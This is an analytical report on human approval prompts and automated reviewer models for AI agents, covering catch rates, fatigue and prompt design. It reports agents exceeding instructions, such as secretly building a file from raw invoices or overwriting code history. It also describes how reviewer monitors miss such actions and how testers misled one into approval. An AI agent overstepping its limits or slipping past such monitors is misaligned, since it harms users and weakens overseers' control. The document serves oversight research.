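Planted errors can distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones, which an approval rate can't do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends putting known errors into an agent's output and counting how many the overseer misses. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a coding study and didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

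Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the most direct evidence that frequent prompts make people less careful with agents. But the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

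The testers were also working in a test environment, so some may have approved a bad command because it couldn't hurt their own projects. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that people catch few harmful commands.

Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the difference from Yan's study. Even early on, Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of harmful actions, compared with 60 per cent for Yan's participants. The testers had code to write and saw shell commands, while Yan's participants only judged requests in plain language. The testers may also have been in the habit of clicking through requests from their ordinary work.

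The wording of a prompt can make a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 people judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user had asked an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file that it had secretly built from raw invoices. Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of prompt:

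| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it was uncertain because the interval included no effect. Half the requests were unsafe, so all four catch rates are probably higher than they would be in daily use. A host may be unable to provide the best of these prompts for an unlabelled tool, because it can show the tool's name and arguments but has no information about the consequence.

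### How low the catch rate can go

Under the error-cost formula, asking is worthwhile only if c, the share of harmful calls that people catch when asked, is greater than k ÷ (p × L). With the earlier figures, where a question costs 10 cents, a harmful call costs 5,000 dollars and 1 call in 10,000 is harmful, people must catch more than 20 per cent of harmful calls.

The 10 cents is reasonable for a person who reads the prompt. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each of their 18 decisions, which is about 8 cents per decision at $36 an hour. The next table applies the formula to the catch rates from the two August experiments.

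| Catch rate | Source | Asking pays if harmful calls exceed | Net value of a prompt at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan, every action approved | 1 in 29,800 | +19.8 cents |
| 17% | Anthropic, early in a session | 1 in 8,500 | −1.5 cents |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 1 in 6,800 | −3.2 cents |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 prompts | 1 in 2,500 | −7.5 cents |

On these assumptions, asking is clearly worthwhile for people like Yan's participants but not for people like Anthropic's testers. The result also depends on p, the share of calls that are harmful, and L, the cost of a harmful call. If 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, a catch rate of 2 per cent is enough. If a harmful call costs only 500 dollars and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, no catch rate is high enough, because each question costs 10 cents and even a perfect reviewer would save only 5 cents per question on average.

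Each question also costs less when people answer without paying attention. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an identity warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds. At 1.5 cents a click, the threshold falls from 20 to 3 per cent, and even the 5 per cent catch rate prevents slightly more loss than the clicks cost. This leaves out the loss from interrupting someone's concentration, which may be larger than the cost of the click.

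If a host currently never asks its users about calls, they stop no harmful ones, so a strict default can only raise that number, provided they leave the prompts on. Fatigue is a more serious objection when the host could ask about some calls and not others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires and found that as the host asks about more actions, the reviewer catches more harm at first and then less. Turan hasn't yet fitted this curve to data from real people.

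Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose people catch 17 per cent of the harmful calls they review when prompts are rare, and 5 per cent when they are prompted about every call. Few destructive tools are labelled as such, so a gate that prompts only for tools declared destructive might cover a fifth of harmful calls, and people would stop 3.4 per cent of the total. Prompting for every call would stop 5 per cent. A gate with a mapper as good as Yan's would send 89 per cent of harmful calls to a person, who would stop about 15 per cent of all harmful calls.

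The strict default therefore still does slightly better than relying on existing labels, but much worse than a gate that can work out which unlabelled tools are dangerous. The figures come from different studies and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but this ranking holds as long as the catch rate falls by a factor of between just over one and about five.

Some methods reduce prompts without labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. The paper contrasts this with "always allow" buttons, which reduce prompts by trusting more actions without making the user aware of it. However, a local sandbox offers little protection against tools that change remote services.

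### Automated review in place of a person

To reduce fatigue, Anthropic and OpenAI have a second model answer most approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit inside the project without review. Calls to outside tools go to a reviewer model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' output so that the agent's arguments and text planted by an attacker can't sway the reviewer toward approval.

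The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary calls, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

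In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic acknowledges that people who read every prompt carefully could be worse off switching to auto mode.

Few of its testers were that careful. The reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved, and let through 6 that a tester had refused. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so this difference could partly reflect who uses each one.

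OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, according to Trębacz and colleagues. It stopped for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval did. But testers misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a security guarantee.

The reviewer is useful for unlabelled tools because it checks each call against the user's request. It can distinguish deleting the test application the user named from deleting the payroll system, whereas even a correct label on `helm_uninstall` would be the same for both. It also works in unattended runs, where Claude Code can look for a safer way to continue after a blocked call, but ends the run after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

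How the system handles a flagged call matters as much as the reviewer's accuracy. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and sent them to a person, but people approved 46 per cent of those requests. Refusing every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked 3 of the 11 actions the user needed.
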